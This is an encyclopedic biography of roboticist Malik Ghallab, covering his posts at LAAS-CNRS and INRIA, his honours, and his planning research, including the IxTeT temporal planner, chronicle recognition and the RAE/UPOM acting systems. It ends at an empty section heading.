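# Malik Ghallab: robotics at LAAS-CNRS, research leadership at INRIA and work on AI planning

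## Education, posts in Toulouse and honours

Malik Ghallab (born 11 January 1951 in Casablanca, Morocco) is a computer scientist who works on robotics and artificial intelligence, especially automated planning. Automated planning uses a model of actions to compute which ones to take, and in what order, to reach a goal. Ghallab has spent most of his career at LAAS-CNRS, a public research laboratory in Toulouse that he directed from 2003 to 2006. He has written textbooks on planning with Dana Nau and Paolo Traverso.

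### Training and early research

Ghallab attended the Lycée Lyautey, a French school in Casablanca, and then took *classes préparatoires*, the post-secondary classes that prepare students for the entrance exams of French engineering schools. He moved to France in August 1971. These details, and most of the exact dates and figures for his later posts, come from a first-person biography on AMiner, a website that compiles profiles of researchers.

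In 1982 Ghallab completed a thesis in automatic control and robotics at Université Paul Sabatier in Toulouse, *Optimisation de processus décisionnels pour la robotique* ("Optimising decision processes for robotics"). His earliest papers listed in dblp, a computer science bibliography, are close to that subject. The first, from 1981, is about production systems, programs made of if-then rules. Such a program has to find which rules match the current facts at every step, and Ghallab used decision trees to reduce the computation this takes. In 1983 he and Dennis Allard published a search algorithm they called "near admissible". An admissible search method always returns an optimal path to the goal if it returns one; a near-admissible method accepts a path that is slightly worse, within a set margin, in exchange for less searching. A 1988 paper with Gonzalo Escalada-Imaz gave an "almost linear"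 algorithm for unification, the operation of finding values for variables that make two logical expressions identical. The algorithm's running time grows nearly in proportion to the size of the expressions.

The common thread is the computation needed to reach a decision, which matters a lot on a robot that has to choose while it moves. In the early 1990s he also worked with Pierrick Grandjean, Eric Dekneuvel and others on perception, combining several sensors to recognise objects and interpret a scene. According to the author's note on the bookseller Uculture's page for the 2004 textbook *Automated Planning*, his main interests lie where robotics and AI meet. The note singles out IxTeT, a planning system that reasons about time.

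### CNRS, LAAS-CNRS and INRIA

Many scientists in French public research hold permanent research jobs outside the universities. Their largest employer is CNRS, the national public research organisation, which covers all the sciences. It runs most of its laboratories jointly with universities, so CNRS researchers, university professors and doctoral students work in the same building and often in the same team.

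At CNRS, *directeur de recherche* (research director) is a senior grade, much like full professor, and its holder need not direct a laboratory. For example, Rachid Alami, a roboticist at LAAS-CNRS and co-author of Ghallab's, joined CNRS as a junior scientist in 1984 and is now a research director emeritus. He also headed a robotics team for ten years, which was a separate job.

Ghallab was a research director by November 2000, when he was listed with that grade on the committee for Mouaddib's *control of progressive and anytime reasoning autonomous agents* (2000), a habilitation, which is the French qualification for supervising doctoral research. *Malik Ghallab*, a profile on the commercial website AI Tool Guru, lists him as a research director only from September 2011. That is at least a decade too late for the promotion, though the date might reflect a return to CNRS after his years at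 INRIA.

LAAS-CNRS is the CNRS laboratory for the analysis and architecture of systems. According to AMiner, it works in four areas: micro and nano systems; the modelling, optimisation and control of dynamic systems; critical computing systems (those whose failure would be dangerous); and robots and autonomous systems.

INRIA is a separate institute, devoted to computer science and applied mathematics. Griset, Cosnard and Ghallab (2007), in *L'Inria a 40 ans*, trace it to January 1967, when the state founded it as IRIA in the context of the Plan Calcul, the government's programme for a national computer industry. It took its present name in December 1979. Industrial policy changed repeatedly both before and after that date, and the institute was nearly abolished more than once. Its basic unit is the project team of 15 to 30 people under one leader. A team lasts seven years on average and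 chooses its own scientific direction. Michel Cosnard, then head of the institute, defended this arrangement by arguing that problems in computer science change fast, need no large instruments and often lie on the border with other disciplines.

### Posts

| Dates | Post | Body |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 to 1993 | Director of the national AI research network (GDR-PRC IA) | Research ministry |
| January 1995 to April 2000 | Head of the Robotics and AI group | LAAS-CNRS |
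| April 2001 to April 2006 | Director of the Robea robotics programme | CNRS |
| January 2003 to December 2006 | Director of the laboratory | LAAS-CNRS |
| January 2007 to August 2010 | Executive officer for research and technology | INRIA |

The dates come from the AMiner biography. Other evidence is incomplete but consistent with them. A biography for a keynote lecture at LIG, the computer science laboratory in Grenoble, gives no dates but lists his responsibilities in the same order, from research programmes to the direction of LAAS-CNRS and then a share in the general management of INRIA. The roboticist Raja Chatila led the LAAS robotics group from 2000 and the laboratory itself from 2007, the years in which Ghallab left those posts.

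His first national post was with the GDR-PRC IA. The name combines *groupement de recherche*, a network that links laboratories working on one subject without merging them, and *programme de recherches coordonnées*, a coordinated research programme. According to AMiner, the research ministry set up the network, which coordinated and funded about 30 laboratories. The funding was more consequential than the coordination because it could shape what the laboratories worked on. The network outlasted his term. It held its fifth national meeting in Nancy in February 1995, and Ghallab contributed to the proceedings a 45-page paper on handling changing and uncertain information in a knowledge base.

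He had just become head of the Robotics and AI group at LAAS-CNRS, which had about 20 faculty members and permanent scientists and more than 30 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. His publications from those years include work with Thierry Vidal and Alami on allocating missions to a large team of robots (1996), and with J. Gout on a task planner for the computer-aided design of a space lander (1998). *An Architecture for Autonomy* (1998), by Alami, Chatila, Sara Fleury, Ghallab and Félix Ingrand, proposed organising an autonomous robot's software in layers. Much of the work on IxTeT also dates from the 1990s.

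### The Robea programme

Robea, short for *Robotique et entités artificielles* ("robotics and artificial entities"), was an interdisciplinary CNRS programme. The foreword to the 2003 proceedings of JNRR, a national meeting on robotics research, credits an earlier CNRS programme, ARA, with organising the French robotics community in the early 1980s. It also presents the Robea projects as examples of how robotics combines several disciplines, including mechanics, computer science, automatic control, electronics and physics.

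According to AMiner, Robea supported 33 projects over five years, and more than 100 academic laboratories took part. These figures imply an average of at least three laboratories per project, so a typical grant paid for a collaboration. CNRS and the research ministry funded the programme, with the participation of INRIA, the aerospace research agency ONERA and other institutes. Ghallab also edited the proceedings of the programme's 2002 and 2004 meetings, which LAAS published.

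Psikharpax, a project to build an artificial rat, is the best documented of the 33. Its partners were two laboratories in Paris, one in Montpellier and two companies. Zapata and Meyer (2005), in *Le Projet Psikharpax*, argued that traditional AI had largely failed to match human intelligence, and that robots engineered for a single task coped badly with surprises. They proposed to start with abilities that people share with animals. The rat was to explore and map its surroundings, then use the map to locate itself and the places where it had met rewards or punishments. It was to learn which behaviours satisfied which needs, pick a goal according to its current need (food when hungry, water when thirsty), and change course under the influence of emotions such as fear.

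The researchers modelled navigation on the rat's hippocampus and tested the model on a wheeled laboratory robot. They modelled the choice of action on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and tested that model on a small Lego robot that had to find two resources to "survive". The Lego robot had no map and could find the right resource in time only by luck, so the team joined the two models in simulation. The simulated robot could take a long, safe route to food or a short, risky one, depending on how urgently it needed to eat. It would also stop for water it came across on the way, and plan a detour when its usual path was blocked.

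The physical rat, with moving eyes, whiskers and electronic ears, was still under construction in 2005. Zapata and Meyer said this was because Robea had not granted the funding they had asked for. The adaptive abilities therefore existed mostly in simulation, and the Paris group was continuing work on the robot with its own funds. Ghallab's programme included the Psikharpax project even though it opposed the tradition of his own research, which relied on explicit models of actions and goals.

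LRI's *Agir, Anticiper, s'Adapter* ("act, anticipate, adapt") describes a project that ran from January 2003 to December 2006 under Michèle Sebag at LRI, a computer science laboratory near Paris. A robot in an open environment needs some model of the world, and this one was to learn its model by predicting its next sensor readings from the current readings and the motor command. This kind of model needs only a record of what the robot sensed and did, not a description of walls or objects. Another project, from 2002, combined computer modelling with experiments in cognitive psychology to study how group members decide what to do by interpreting one another's actions. According to LRDE's *Interactive autonomous agents*, partners in Paris and Barcelona worked on it with LRDE, a software laboratory that wrote a simulator to replace MIT's StarLogo.

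LAAS-CNRS also held a Robea grant, for a project called HR+. A project sheet for its robotics group lists 100,000 euros for HR+ between September 2001 and September 2004, and 750,000 euros over four years from the European project COGNIRON. If HR+ was typical, Robea's grants were enough to bring laboratories together and pay for some of the work but hardly enough to build an ambitious machine, which is consistent with Psikharpax.

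### Directing LAAS-CNRS, and teaching

Ghallab became director of LAAS-CNRS in January 2003 and ran Robea alongside it for more than three years. The laboratory had over 600 faculty members, scientists, engineers, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, and about 250 other graduate students. He was now responsible for all four of its research areas, three of them outside robotics.

The AI Tool Guru profile also credits him with helping to establish and coordinate the "competitiveness cluster" for aeronautics, space and embedded systems, which brought together roughly 500 companies. A competitiveness cluster is a state-approved grouping of firms, laboratories and universities in one region. The claim is plausible because the government named the first clusters in 2005, midway through his directorship, but the profile is weak evidence because it gets his CNRS grade wrong. He left for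 INRIA at the start of 2007, and LAAS-CNRS's *Malik Ghallab* now lists him in the laboratory's Robotics and InteractionS team.

Teaching was a smaller part of his career, as is usual for a CNRS researcher. According to the same AI Tool Guru profile, the only source for his teaching, he taught graduate courses in robotics and AI in Toulouse's doctoral schools, at the national aerospace engineering school (*École nationale supérieure de l'aéronautique et de l'espace*) and at the telecommunications school in Paris.

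### Honours and learned societies

The French Association for Artificial Intelligence made Ghallab an honorary member in 2005. The list of honorary members in the association's bulletin, AFIA (2012), has 20 other names, including Alain Colmerauer, one of the creators of the programming language Prolog, and Sebag of the Robea project above. According to LIG's biography, which does not name an office, Ghallab also held responsibilities in the association.

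In 2008 Linköping University in Sweden made him an honorary doctor of its Faculty of Science and Engineering. The university's *Honorary Doctors* gives only a general criterion for the degree, a contribution to society or to the faculty's research or education, and no specific reason for his award. Earlier recipients in the same faculty include the computing pioneers Grace Hopper (1980) and John McCarthy (1986), who coined the term "artificial intelligence".

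He is also a fellow of ECCAI, the federation of Europe's national AI societies, now called EurAI. He became a fellow in 1999 or later, since the programme began that year. ECCAI (1999) reserved the fellowship for people with "significant and sustained contributions to the field of AI in Europe", normally over a decade or more after the doctorate, and also counted service to the AI community. The board chose the first 27 fellows mainly from former chairs of ECCAI and of its conference programme, and from Europeans who were already fellows of the American AI association. For later rounds, member societies and their members could nominate candidates to a committee of six fellows and the ECCAI chair. EurAI's *Fellows* limits the number of fellows to 3% of the total membership.

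Ghallab was the first-named editor of the proceedings of ECAI 2008, ECCAI's main conference, held in Patras, Greece. According to ECCAI's *Minutes* (2008), he presented the conference's figures to the general assembly, including 120 accepted full papers.

The main body in his speciality is ICAPS, which runs the international conference on automated planning and scheduling. LIG's biography mentions responsibilities there too, again without a title. He had been active in one of its predecessors, the AIPS conference, and edited the proceedings of its April 2002 meeting in Toulouse with Joachim Hertzberg and Traverso. The following year AIPS merged with the European planning conference to form ICAPS. Ghallab was an invited speaker at the 2014 ICAPS meeting, with sponsorship from ECCAI (2014).

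## Planning with time for robots: the IxTeT system

In the 2000s, planning researchers at LAAS-CNRS tested their programs on the mission of a planetary rover exploring unknown ground. The rover had to photograph certain places and send data to an orbiter, which it could reach only during fixed time windows. It drove with its cameras pointing forward, took pictures with them pointing down, and had to stand still to take pictures or communicate. Nobody could predict exactly how long a drive or a transmission would last.

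IxTeT, which Ghallab and Hervé Laruelle described in 1994, made time part of the plan. A plan that is only a sequence of steps can put a robot's drive before taking a picture, but it cannot represent that the drive has to end before a time window closes, or that two activities may overlap as long as the battery can supply both. *FAPE* (Bit-Monnot, Ghallab and colleagues, 2020) adds other cases: an action that takes effect partway through, an expected event that the plan's actions do not cause, and an action that holds something steady instead of changing it, such as tracking a target.

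### A-epsilon

A richer language gives a planner more options, so the search for a plan takes longer. Ghallab had worked on search time a decade earlier. In 1983 he and Allard presented A-epsilon, a near-admissible variant of A*, the standard method for finding a lowest-cost path. A* keeps a list of partial paths and scores each by adding its cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost. As long as the estimate is never too high, the lowest score on the list cannot exceed C*, the cost of the best complete path. A* always extends the path with the lowest score, and it can waste a lot of time switching among paths that are almost equally good.

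A-epsilon may extend any path whose score is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest score, so it can stay with a path that is nearly finished. The user sets ε. The cost of the solution it returns is at most (1 + ε) times the optimal cost, or 10% above it when ε = 0.1. The time saved depends on the problem and is not guaranteed.

### How IxTeT represents a plan

IxTeT describes the world with attributes, such as the rover's location or the direction of its camera, each of which has one value at any moment. A condition is a statement that an attribute keeps a value between two time points, such as the camera pointing down from t1 to t2. An event is a statement that the value changes at a time point, such as the location changing from the base to the rock at t3. Other statements concern resources, which an action can use temporarily (such as battery power), consume or produce.

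IxTeT represents an action as a chronicle, a set of such statements with constraints on the delays between their time points. The initial situation, the goals and expected events take the same form, so the orbiter's time windows need no special treatment.

The time points form a temporal constraint network. Bit-Monnot and Morris (2023) give the standard definition of its simplest form in *Dynamic Controllability of Temporal Plans in Uncertain and Partially Observable Environments*. A link from A to B with bounds [l, u] means that B comes at least l and at most u time units after A. Each link is equivalent to two inequalities, B − A ≤ u and A − B ≤ −l. If one draws each inequality as an arrow labelled with its number, the network is consistent exactly when no closed loop of arrows has a negative sum.

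While building a plan, the planner has to check repeatedly whether one time point must come before another. Ghallab and Alaoui (1989) proposed a data structure for these checks in *Managing Efficiently Temporal Relations Through Indexed Spanning Trees*. The "before" relations form a graph, and a spanning tree is a selection of its links that reaches every point by a single route. If the points in the tree have suitable index numbers, the planner can tell whether one point lies below another by comparing two numbers. Only relations that the tree leaves out require a search.

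In *Real-time model based diagnosis of gas turbines*, Milne and Travé-Massuyès (1993) called IxTeT's time manager the only known system with linear performance for both updating and retrieving data. Both had ties to the system they were assessing, since they took part in a project that used IxTeT and Travé-Massuyès worked at LAAS-CNRS.

### Finding and repairing flaws

IxTeT starts from a plan that contains only the initial situation, the expected events and the goals. It then repeatedly finds the flaws, lists the possible repairs for each, applies one, and propagates the new constraints through the network. If a repair leads to a dead end, the planner goes back and tries another.

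| Flaw | Example | Possible repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported condition | The rover must be at the rock, but no event puts it there | Link the condition to an event already in the plan, or add an action |
| Conflict | One action turns the camera during another's exposure | Put one action before the other |
| Over-used resource | Activities that may overlap draw more power than the battery can supply | Put one activity before another, or add an action that supplies more |

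Lack of support can be subtle. In an example from Bit-Monnot and colleagues, a truck drives from dock 1 to some dock d, stays there for a while, and later leaves d for dock 4. The departure is unsupported because the plan does not state where the truck is between the end of the stay and the departure. The planner can extend the stay until the departure, or add another trip that brings the truck back to d in time. It can choose d later, provided that d is connected to docks 1 and 4.

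Leaving d open is an example of least commitment, the principle IxTeT uses to choose repairs. Every repair rules out some ways of completing the plan, and the planner prefers the one that rules out the fewest. It also deals early with flaws that have only one repair, or one that is clearly less restrictive than the others, because those choices are easy. The finished plan is still flexible, since it gives ranges of times and leaves the exact times to be settled during execution.

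Conflicts over shared resources are harder to detect than conflicts between two actions. Suppose a battery supplies 100 watts and three instruments draw 40 watts each. Any two can run together, but all three cannot, so checking pairs will not reveal the problem. Laborie and Ghallab (1995), in *Planning with Sharable Resource Constraints*, solved this with a graph in which each node is one use of the resource and a line joins two uses that might overlap in time. If every pair in a group is joined, the group is called a clique, and its uses might all happen at once. Their algorithm searches for cliques whose total demand is too high. In the battery example, the conflict is resolved if any one instrument finishes before another starts, and the planner can pick the order that restricts the rest of the plan least. Laborie and Ghallab reported satisfactory tests in several application domains.

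### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a rover leaves at minute 0 and travels for 5 to 10 minutes. On arrival it starts a measurement that takes 2 to 3 minutes, and everything must end within 9 minutes.

The measurement must end by minute 9 and takes at least 2 minutes, so the rover must arrive by minute 7. Propagation therefore narrows the arrival from between minutes 5 and 10 to between minutes 5 and 7, and places the end of the measurement between minutes 7 and 9. The loop of arrows through the deadline, the shortest measurement and the shortest trip sums to 9 − 2 − 5 = 2, which is not negative, so the plan is consistent. With a deadline of 6 minutes, the sum would be −1, and the planner could reject the plan immediately.

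Consistency only means that some choice of times works, so a consistent plan can still fail. If the rover can set its speed, it can aim for minute 6. But if ground conditions determine the travel time, the trip may take 8 minutes, and the measurement will then end at minute 10 at the earliest.

Thierry Vidal and Ghallab took up this problem in *Dealing with Uncertain Durations in Temporal Constraint Networks Dedicated to Planning* (1996). They separated the durations that a robot chooses from contingent ones, which start when the robot acts but end at a time it doesn't control. Later work developed this distinction into a precise test called dynamic controllability. A plan passes if the robot can time its actions using only what it has observed so far and still meet every constraint, however long the contingent durations turn out to be.

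What the robot can observe then becomes important. In a variant of the illustration, the deadline is minute 13 and the measurement must start within 2 minutes of arrival. A rover that can detect its arrival starts measuring at once and finishes by minute 13 even in the worst case. If its wheels slip and it cannot tell whether it has arrived, no fixed starting time works, because it would have to start no earlier than minute 10 in case the trip takes 10 minutes, and no later than minute 7 in case it takes 5.

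The usual tests covered only plans in which the robot observes every contingent event. *Which Contingent Events to Observe for the Dynamic Controllability of a Plan* (Bit-Monnot, Ghallab and Ingrand, 2016) gives a test for plans in which some of these events are invisible. It also gives an algorithm that selects which events the robot should observe and adds sensing actions to make the plan controllable. For the rover, this could mean adding an action that checks its position near the rock. A planner can run both procedures while building the plan.

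The 2016 test is sound, meaning that any plan it accepts is controllable. But according to Bit-Monnot and Morris, it is complete only for some networks, so it can reject a controllable plan. As an example of a case it cannot handle, they describe two friends meeting for lunch, neither of whom should wait more than 5 minutes. One friend spends 15 to 30 minutes on an errand at the post office and then drives for 15 to 20 minutes. The other lives 7 to 10 minutes from the restaurant and cannot see the first one leave the post office, but receives a text message 1 to 2 minutes later. If the second friend sets out 7 minutes after the message, neither waits more than 5 minutes, because the second arrives 15 to 19 minutes after the first has left the post office, and the first arrives after 15 to 20. Bit-Monnot and Morris's algorithm handles every network of this type, in a number of steps that grows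 polynomially with the network's size.

### Chronicle recognition

A chronicle can also be used to recognise what is happening. The program receives a stream of events, each with a label and a time, and must find sets of events that fit a known pattern. *Situation Recognition* (Dousson, Gaborit and Ghallab, 1993) describes a system that does this as the events happen.

Suppose a pattern consists of a pump starting, the pressure rising 5 to 10 seconds later, and a valve opening within 3 seconds of that. When a pump starts at second 100, the program opens a partial match and computes that the pressure must rise between seconds 105 and 110. If the pressure rises at 107, the window for the valve becomes 107 to 110. If second 110 passes without a rise, the program discards the match. It must keep several partial matches at once, because a second start of the pump might be the one that completes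 the pattern. The time windows limit the number of partial matches and let the program predict what should happen next.

Dousson and colleagues tested the system on surveillance with a multisensory perception machine, which Ghallab had worked on with Grandjean and Dekneuvel. The system's best documented industrial use is TIGER, a European project to monitor gas turbines. Plants often have no spare turbine, so an unexpected stop is expensive. Milne and Trave-Massuyes say TIGER was tested on a turbine at Exxon Chemical in Scotland and an auxiliary power unit at Dassault Aviation in France.

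For TIGER, engineers encoded normal operation in IxTeT as situations that should complete, so a deviation was a first sign of trouble. They also encoded specific faults, for which a completed match raised the alarm. A separate rule system, KHEOPS, handled the fastest checks. It compiled its rules into a decision network, much as Ghallab had used decision trees in 1981, and the longest path through the network determined the maximum response time. For 5,000 rules on a processor of the period, this was a tenth of a second.

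*TIGER* (Milne, Nicol and colleagues, 1994), which Ghallab and Dousson co-wrote, describes the aim as telling whether a system is working properly and, if not, finding the cause. By 1996, TIGER was in use at Exxon's ethylene plant in Fife (Milne, Nicol and colleagues, 1996). This is good evidence that chronicle recognition was used outside the laboratory, although the reports come from people who built the system. TIGER also combined several methods, so its adoption does not show how much the chronicles contributed. A second application was supervising an electrical network. Ingrand's publication list includes a 1998 paper, written with Ghallab and two others, on extending IxTeT for this purpose.

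### From the planner to the robot

Félix Ingrand, a roboticist at LAAS-CNRS, has been one of Ghallab's most regular co-authors. Their 1998 paper, *An Architecture for Autonomy*, divides a robot's software into three levels. The functional level, at the bottom, contains modules that have to react quickly, for tasks such as locating the robot or avoiding obstacles. The control level above it checks the requests sent to these modules and blocks unsafe combinations. The decision level at the top holds the planner and an executive that turns each planned action into requests. This division gives the planner time to compute while the modules keep the robot from hitting things.

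IxTeT originally only produced plans. Lemai and Ingrand's *Interleaving Temporal Planning and Execution* (2003) presented an extension, IxTeT-eXeC, that also controls execution, repairs the plan, and plans again when necessary. The French space agency CNES and the satellite maker Astrium paid for part of the work. The constraint network is also useful during execution. If the rover in the first version of the example arrives at minute 6, that value replaces the range from 5 to 7, and propagation shows that the measurement must end between minutes 8 and 9.

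Benoit Morisset and Ghallab used learning to approach a problem that the work above does not address, how a robot should drive down a cluttered corridor. Their work on it appears in dblp from 2001 onwards. They described their system, Robel, in a 2004 paper with Guillaume Infantes and Ingrand and in a longer article of their own in 2008. The robot, an indoor machine at LAAS-CNRS called Diligent, had to navigate to a given place.

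Diligent had several functions for locating itself, planning a path and avoiding obstacles, and each of them failed in some conditions. Locating the robot by laser, for example, works poorly in a long bare corridor. The researchers combined the functions into several complete ways of navigating, and Robel learned when to use each one. It described the robot's situation by features such as the clutter around it and the uncertainty of its position. From trial runs it estimated how likely each way of navigating was to lead from one situation to another, and at what cost. These estimates define a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice under uncertainty. Solving it gives a policy, which specifies the best choice for every situation. The policy does not depend on a map of one building because the features describe situations rather than places.

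In two later projects, Ghallab and his colleagues learned models of how a robot actually behaves. With Maria Fox, Infantes and Derek Long (2006), he used recorded sensor data to learn a hidden Markov model of navigation, in which the robot moves between states that can only be inferred from its observations. They compared the model's explanation of a run with a human observer's interpretation. Infantes, Ghallab and Ingrand (2011) learned a richer probabilistic model, a dynamic Bayesian network, and then used it to adjust the robot's behaviour during navigation. They argued that the action models written for planners are generally too coarse to represent how a robot really behaves, a criticism that also applies to IxTeT.

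In their survey *Deliberation for Autonomous Robots*, accepted in 2014 and published in 2017, Ingrand and Ghallab treat planning as one of five functions of deliberation, alongside acting, observing, monitoring and learning. They favour research that integrates several of these functions on real robots.

### Search cost, hand-written models and FAPE

IxTeT's flexibility made its search slow. Many planners move from one complete state of the world to the next, and researchers have found good ways to estimate how far a state is from the goal. A partial plan in IxTeT stands for many possible states, so that distance is harder to estimate.

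A reimplementation of the planner entered parts of the 2002 international planning competition. Long and Fox (2003), in *IxTeT*, reported that it ran into a number of difficulties, which made its performance hard to evaluate, but they credited IxTeT with many important contributions to planning with time and resources. The result is weak evidence about the method because it concerns one new implementation.

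FAPE, the Flexible Acting and Planning Environment, was a later system developed in Toulouse. Arthur Bit-Monnot, Ghallab, Ingrand and David E. Smith, formerly of NASA, kept the timed conditions and events and made two main additions. The first is a hierarchy of tasks. A modeler can specify that transporting a container consists of loading it, moving the truck and unloading it, and can forbid the planner from using certain actions except as part of such a task. This removes many useless combinations of actions before the search begins.

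The second addition is a reachability analysis. FAPE solves a simplified version of the problem to compute the earliest time each condition could hold and each action could start. It discards actions that can never happen and uses the rest to work out which chains of actions could lead to a goal. This gives the search some of the guidance that IxTeT lacked.

On standard test problems, Bit-Monnot and colleagues found FAPE competitive with planners that have less expressive languages, and generally better than them when it was given a hierarchy. So the speed disadvantage was not inherent in planning with timelines. But the best results depended on extra knowledge that a person had to write for each domain, so FAPE reduced the search needed without reducing the modelling work, and may even have increased it.

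## From planning to acting: work with Dana Nau and Paolo Traverso

In their work together, Ghallab, Dana Nau and Paolo Traverso also repeatedly criticise planners' action models as too coarse to represent how a robot behaves. Nau, now professor emeritus at the University of Maryland, developed SHOP and SHOP2, planners that break tasks into smaller tasks. He also devised the game-playing algorithm in the program that won the 1997 world computer bridge championship. Traverso works on planning under uncertainty at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, Italy, and directed its computing centre from 2007 to 2020.

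### Three textbooks

Their first book, *Automated Planning: Theory and Practice* (2004), is about computing plans. More than ten years later, the foreword to *Automated Planning and Acting* still called it the only comprehensive textbook on the subject.

By then the three had changed their focus. In a 2014 position paper they argued for "the actor's view", in which a robot or program keeps planning while it acts instead of finishing a plan and then executing it. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2016) developed this view in the textbook *Automated Planning and Acting*. The book's main addition for the work described below was the Refinement Acting Engine (RAE), a program that decides how to carry out tasks while they are under way.

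The third book, *Acting, Planning, and Learning* by Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2025), has 632 pages and adds learning. Seven of its eight parts each cover one kind of model, such as probabilistic or temporal, and explain how to act, plan and learn with it. The part on time uses chronicles, as IxTeT did. The book compares planning to a light on the road ahead rather than a rail that runs all the way to the goal.

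### Descriptive models and PDDL

A descriptive model specifies when an action is possible and what it changes. Planning researchers commonly write such models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which appeared in 1998. A committee led by Drew McDermott of Yale designed it so that entrants to the first international planning competition could run their planners on the same problems. The other members were Ghallab, Adele Howe, Craig Knoblock, Ashwin Ram, Manuela Veloso, Daniel Weld and David Wilkins. Citations often put Ghallab first because they list the names alphabetically.

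In PDDL, the action of taking a book from a shelf could look like this:

```
(:action take
  :parameters (?b - book ?s - shelf)
  :precondition (and (on ?b ?s) (within-reach ?s) (hand-free))
  :effect (and (holding ?b) (not (on ?b ?s)) (not (hand-free))))
```

If the three preconditions hold, the planner may apply the action. It then computes the next state by adding one fact and deleting two. This takes very little time, so the planner can compare a huge number of action sequences.

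In the pre-publication version of *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024) use the same example to explain why a robot can't take a book using this model. The robot needs to know exactly where the book is, whether there is room for its fingers, which grasp will work and which movements will pull the book out. It also needs a way to respond if someone is standing in front of the shelf. These details belong in an operational model, a program that specifies how to perform the action.

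Ghallab, Nau and Traverso also explain why planners leave the details out. Detailed models are hard to write, may require information that nobody has at planning time, and slow the search. The usual solution is to give the planner a simpler model and the robot a detailed one.

*Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* (Patra, Mason, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2020) argues against this solution. Planning and acting depend on each other too closely for a robot to reason well with separate models. Somebody also has to write both models, and it is hard to verify that they agree, which matters for a self-driving car or a robot that works beside people. Since a descriptive model alone can't control a robot, the paper concludes that the planner should use the operational one. This removes the mismatch, but the planner now has to search through programs,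 which is much harder than searching through actions like the one above.

### How RAE carries out a task

RAE is modelled on PRS, an older system that runs hand-written procedures to reach goals or react to events. In RAE these procedures are called refinement methods. Each has a task it can perform, a precondition, and a body, which is a program that may contain tests, loops, commands to the robot and smaller tasks.

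Patra and colleagues give the example of a ground robot that needs supplies for a rescue. One method sends it to the base to load them. Another finds the nearest robot that has medicine, drives there and takes over the supplies. RAE proceeds as follows:

1. A task arrives, and RAE observes the current state.
2. RAE finds the methods for that task whose preconditions hold. If a method leaves something open, such as which robot to use, each possible value gives a separate option.
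3. RAE chooses one. Without a planner, it takes the first in a preset order.
4. RAE runs the body step by step. It sends each command to the robot and attends to other tasks while it waits. If a step is itself a task, RAE chooses a method for it in the same way and returns to the original body afterwards.
5. If a command fails, the method fails. RAE observes the state again and chooses another applicable method that it has not yet tried for this task. If there is none, the method one level up fails as well, and RAE looks for an alternative there. The whole task fails only when no alternatives remain at the top.

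The retry in step 5 differs from backtracking in a planner, which can return to an earlier state. If the ground robot has driven across the area before its method fails, it has to continue from its new position, and the set of applicable methods may have changed.

RAE does not repeat a failed method, which can be too cautious. A grasp that failed because of a noisy camera image might work the second time. For such cases, Patra and colleagues suggest writing loops into the method or letting RAE repeat the method a limited number of times.

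### How UPOM chooses a method

A preset order doesn't change with circumstances. Fetching supplies from another robot, for example, may be best when that robot is nearby and a waste of time otherwise.

Earlier planners had tackled this choice. PropicePlan (1999) added planning to PRS, and SeRPE, from the 2016 textbook, added it to RAE. Both assumed that actions have predictable effects. RAEplan allowed for uncertain effects by simulating them, but the number of simulations grew exponentially as the search became wider or deeper.

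UPOM replaced RAEplan. It adapts UCT, a search method widely used in game-playing programs. UPOM follows the methods' programs much as RAE would, but it draws each command's result at random from a simulator or a table of probabilities. Each simulated run, called a rollout, ends when the task succeeds, something fails, or the run reaches a depth limit, where UPOM estimates the value of what remains.

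Whenever a rollout reaches a task, UPOM has to pick a method to simulate. It tries each applicable method once, and after that picks the method m with the highest value of

Q(m) + C √(ln N / n(m)).

Q(m) is the average utility of m in the rollouts so far, n(m) is the number of times UPOM has tried m, and N is the total number of tries for all methods of the task. The second term, weighted by the constant C, is large for methods that UPOM has rarely tried.

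Suppose one method has averaged 0.5 over 80 rollouts and another 0.4 over 20. With C = 1, their scores are about 0.74 and 0.88, so UPOM simulates the second, whose low average may be due to chance. With C = 0.1, the scores are about 0.52 and 0.45, so it simulates the first.

After each rollout, UPOM updates the averages, and at the end it recommends the method with the highest average. RAE can interrupt it at any time and use the best method found so far. Because UPOM recommends a method only for the current task rather than a complete plan, RAE calls it again at the next task, starting from the state it then observes.

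Patra and colleagues proved that UPOM's choice converges to the best method as the number of rollouts grows. The proof assumes no depth limit and an environment that changes only through the robot's actions, whereas RAE is meant for environments that also change in other ways.

### Efficiency or success

What counts as "best" depends on the utility, and Patra and colleagues define two. Efficiency is 1 divided by the total cost for a successful rollout and 0 for a failed one. The success ratio is 1 for a successful rollout and 0 for a failed one, so its average is the probability of success.

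Suppose methods A and B each consist of a single action, and A succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 20, while B succeeds 60% of the time at a cost of 10.

| Utility | Method A | Method B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected efficiency | 0.9 × 1/20 = 0.045 | 0.6 × 1/10 = 0.060 | B |
| Success ratio | 0.9 | 0.6 | A |

Which utility to use depends largely on what happens after a failure. UPOM's rollouts stop at the first failure, whereas RAE would go on to try the other method. If a failed attempt has the same cost as a successful one and does no other harm, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 18 when starting with B and 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 21 when starting with A. Either order succeeds 96% of the time, so B is the better first choice. But if a failure leaves the robot stranded with an empty battery, it cannot try the other method, so A is much safer.

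### What the system learns

Long rollouts take time, and the usual ways of guiding a planner's search do not work on programs. Patra and colleagues therefore ran RAE and UPOM on randomly generated tasks in simulation and trained small neural networks on the results.

They trained one network to learn which method UPOM tends to choose for a given task and state, so RAE can use it when there is no time to plan. Other networks fill in details that a method doesn't specify, such as which robot to send. They also trained a network to estimate a method's utility, which lets UPOM end its rollouts early.

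The researchers trained the network that chooses methods either on only the UPOM choices that had led to success or on all of UPOM's choices. Using all of them generally worked better. Many failures came from random outside events and were weak evidence about the quality of the choice, so discarding those cases mainly reduced the training data. On cases held out from training, the network matched UPOM's choice 65% to 91% of the time, depending on the domain.

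### Tests in simulation

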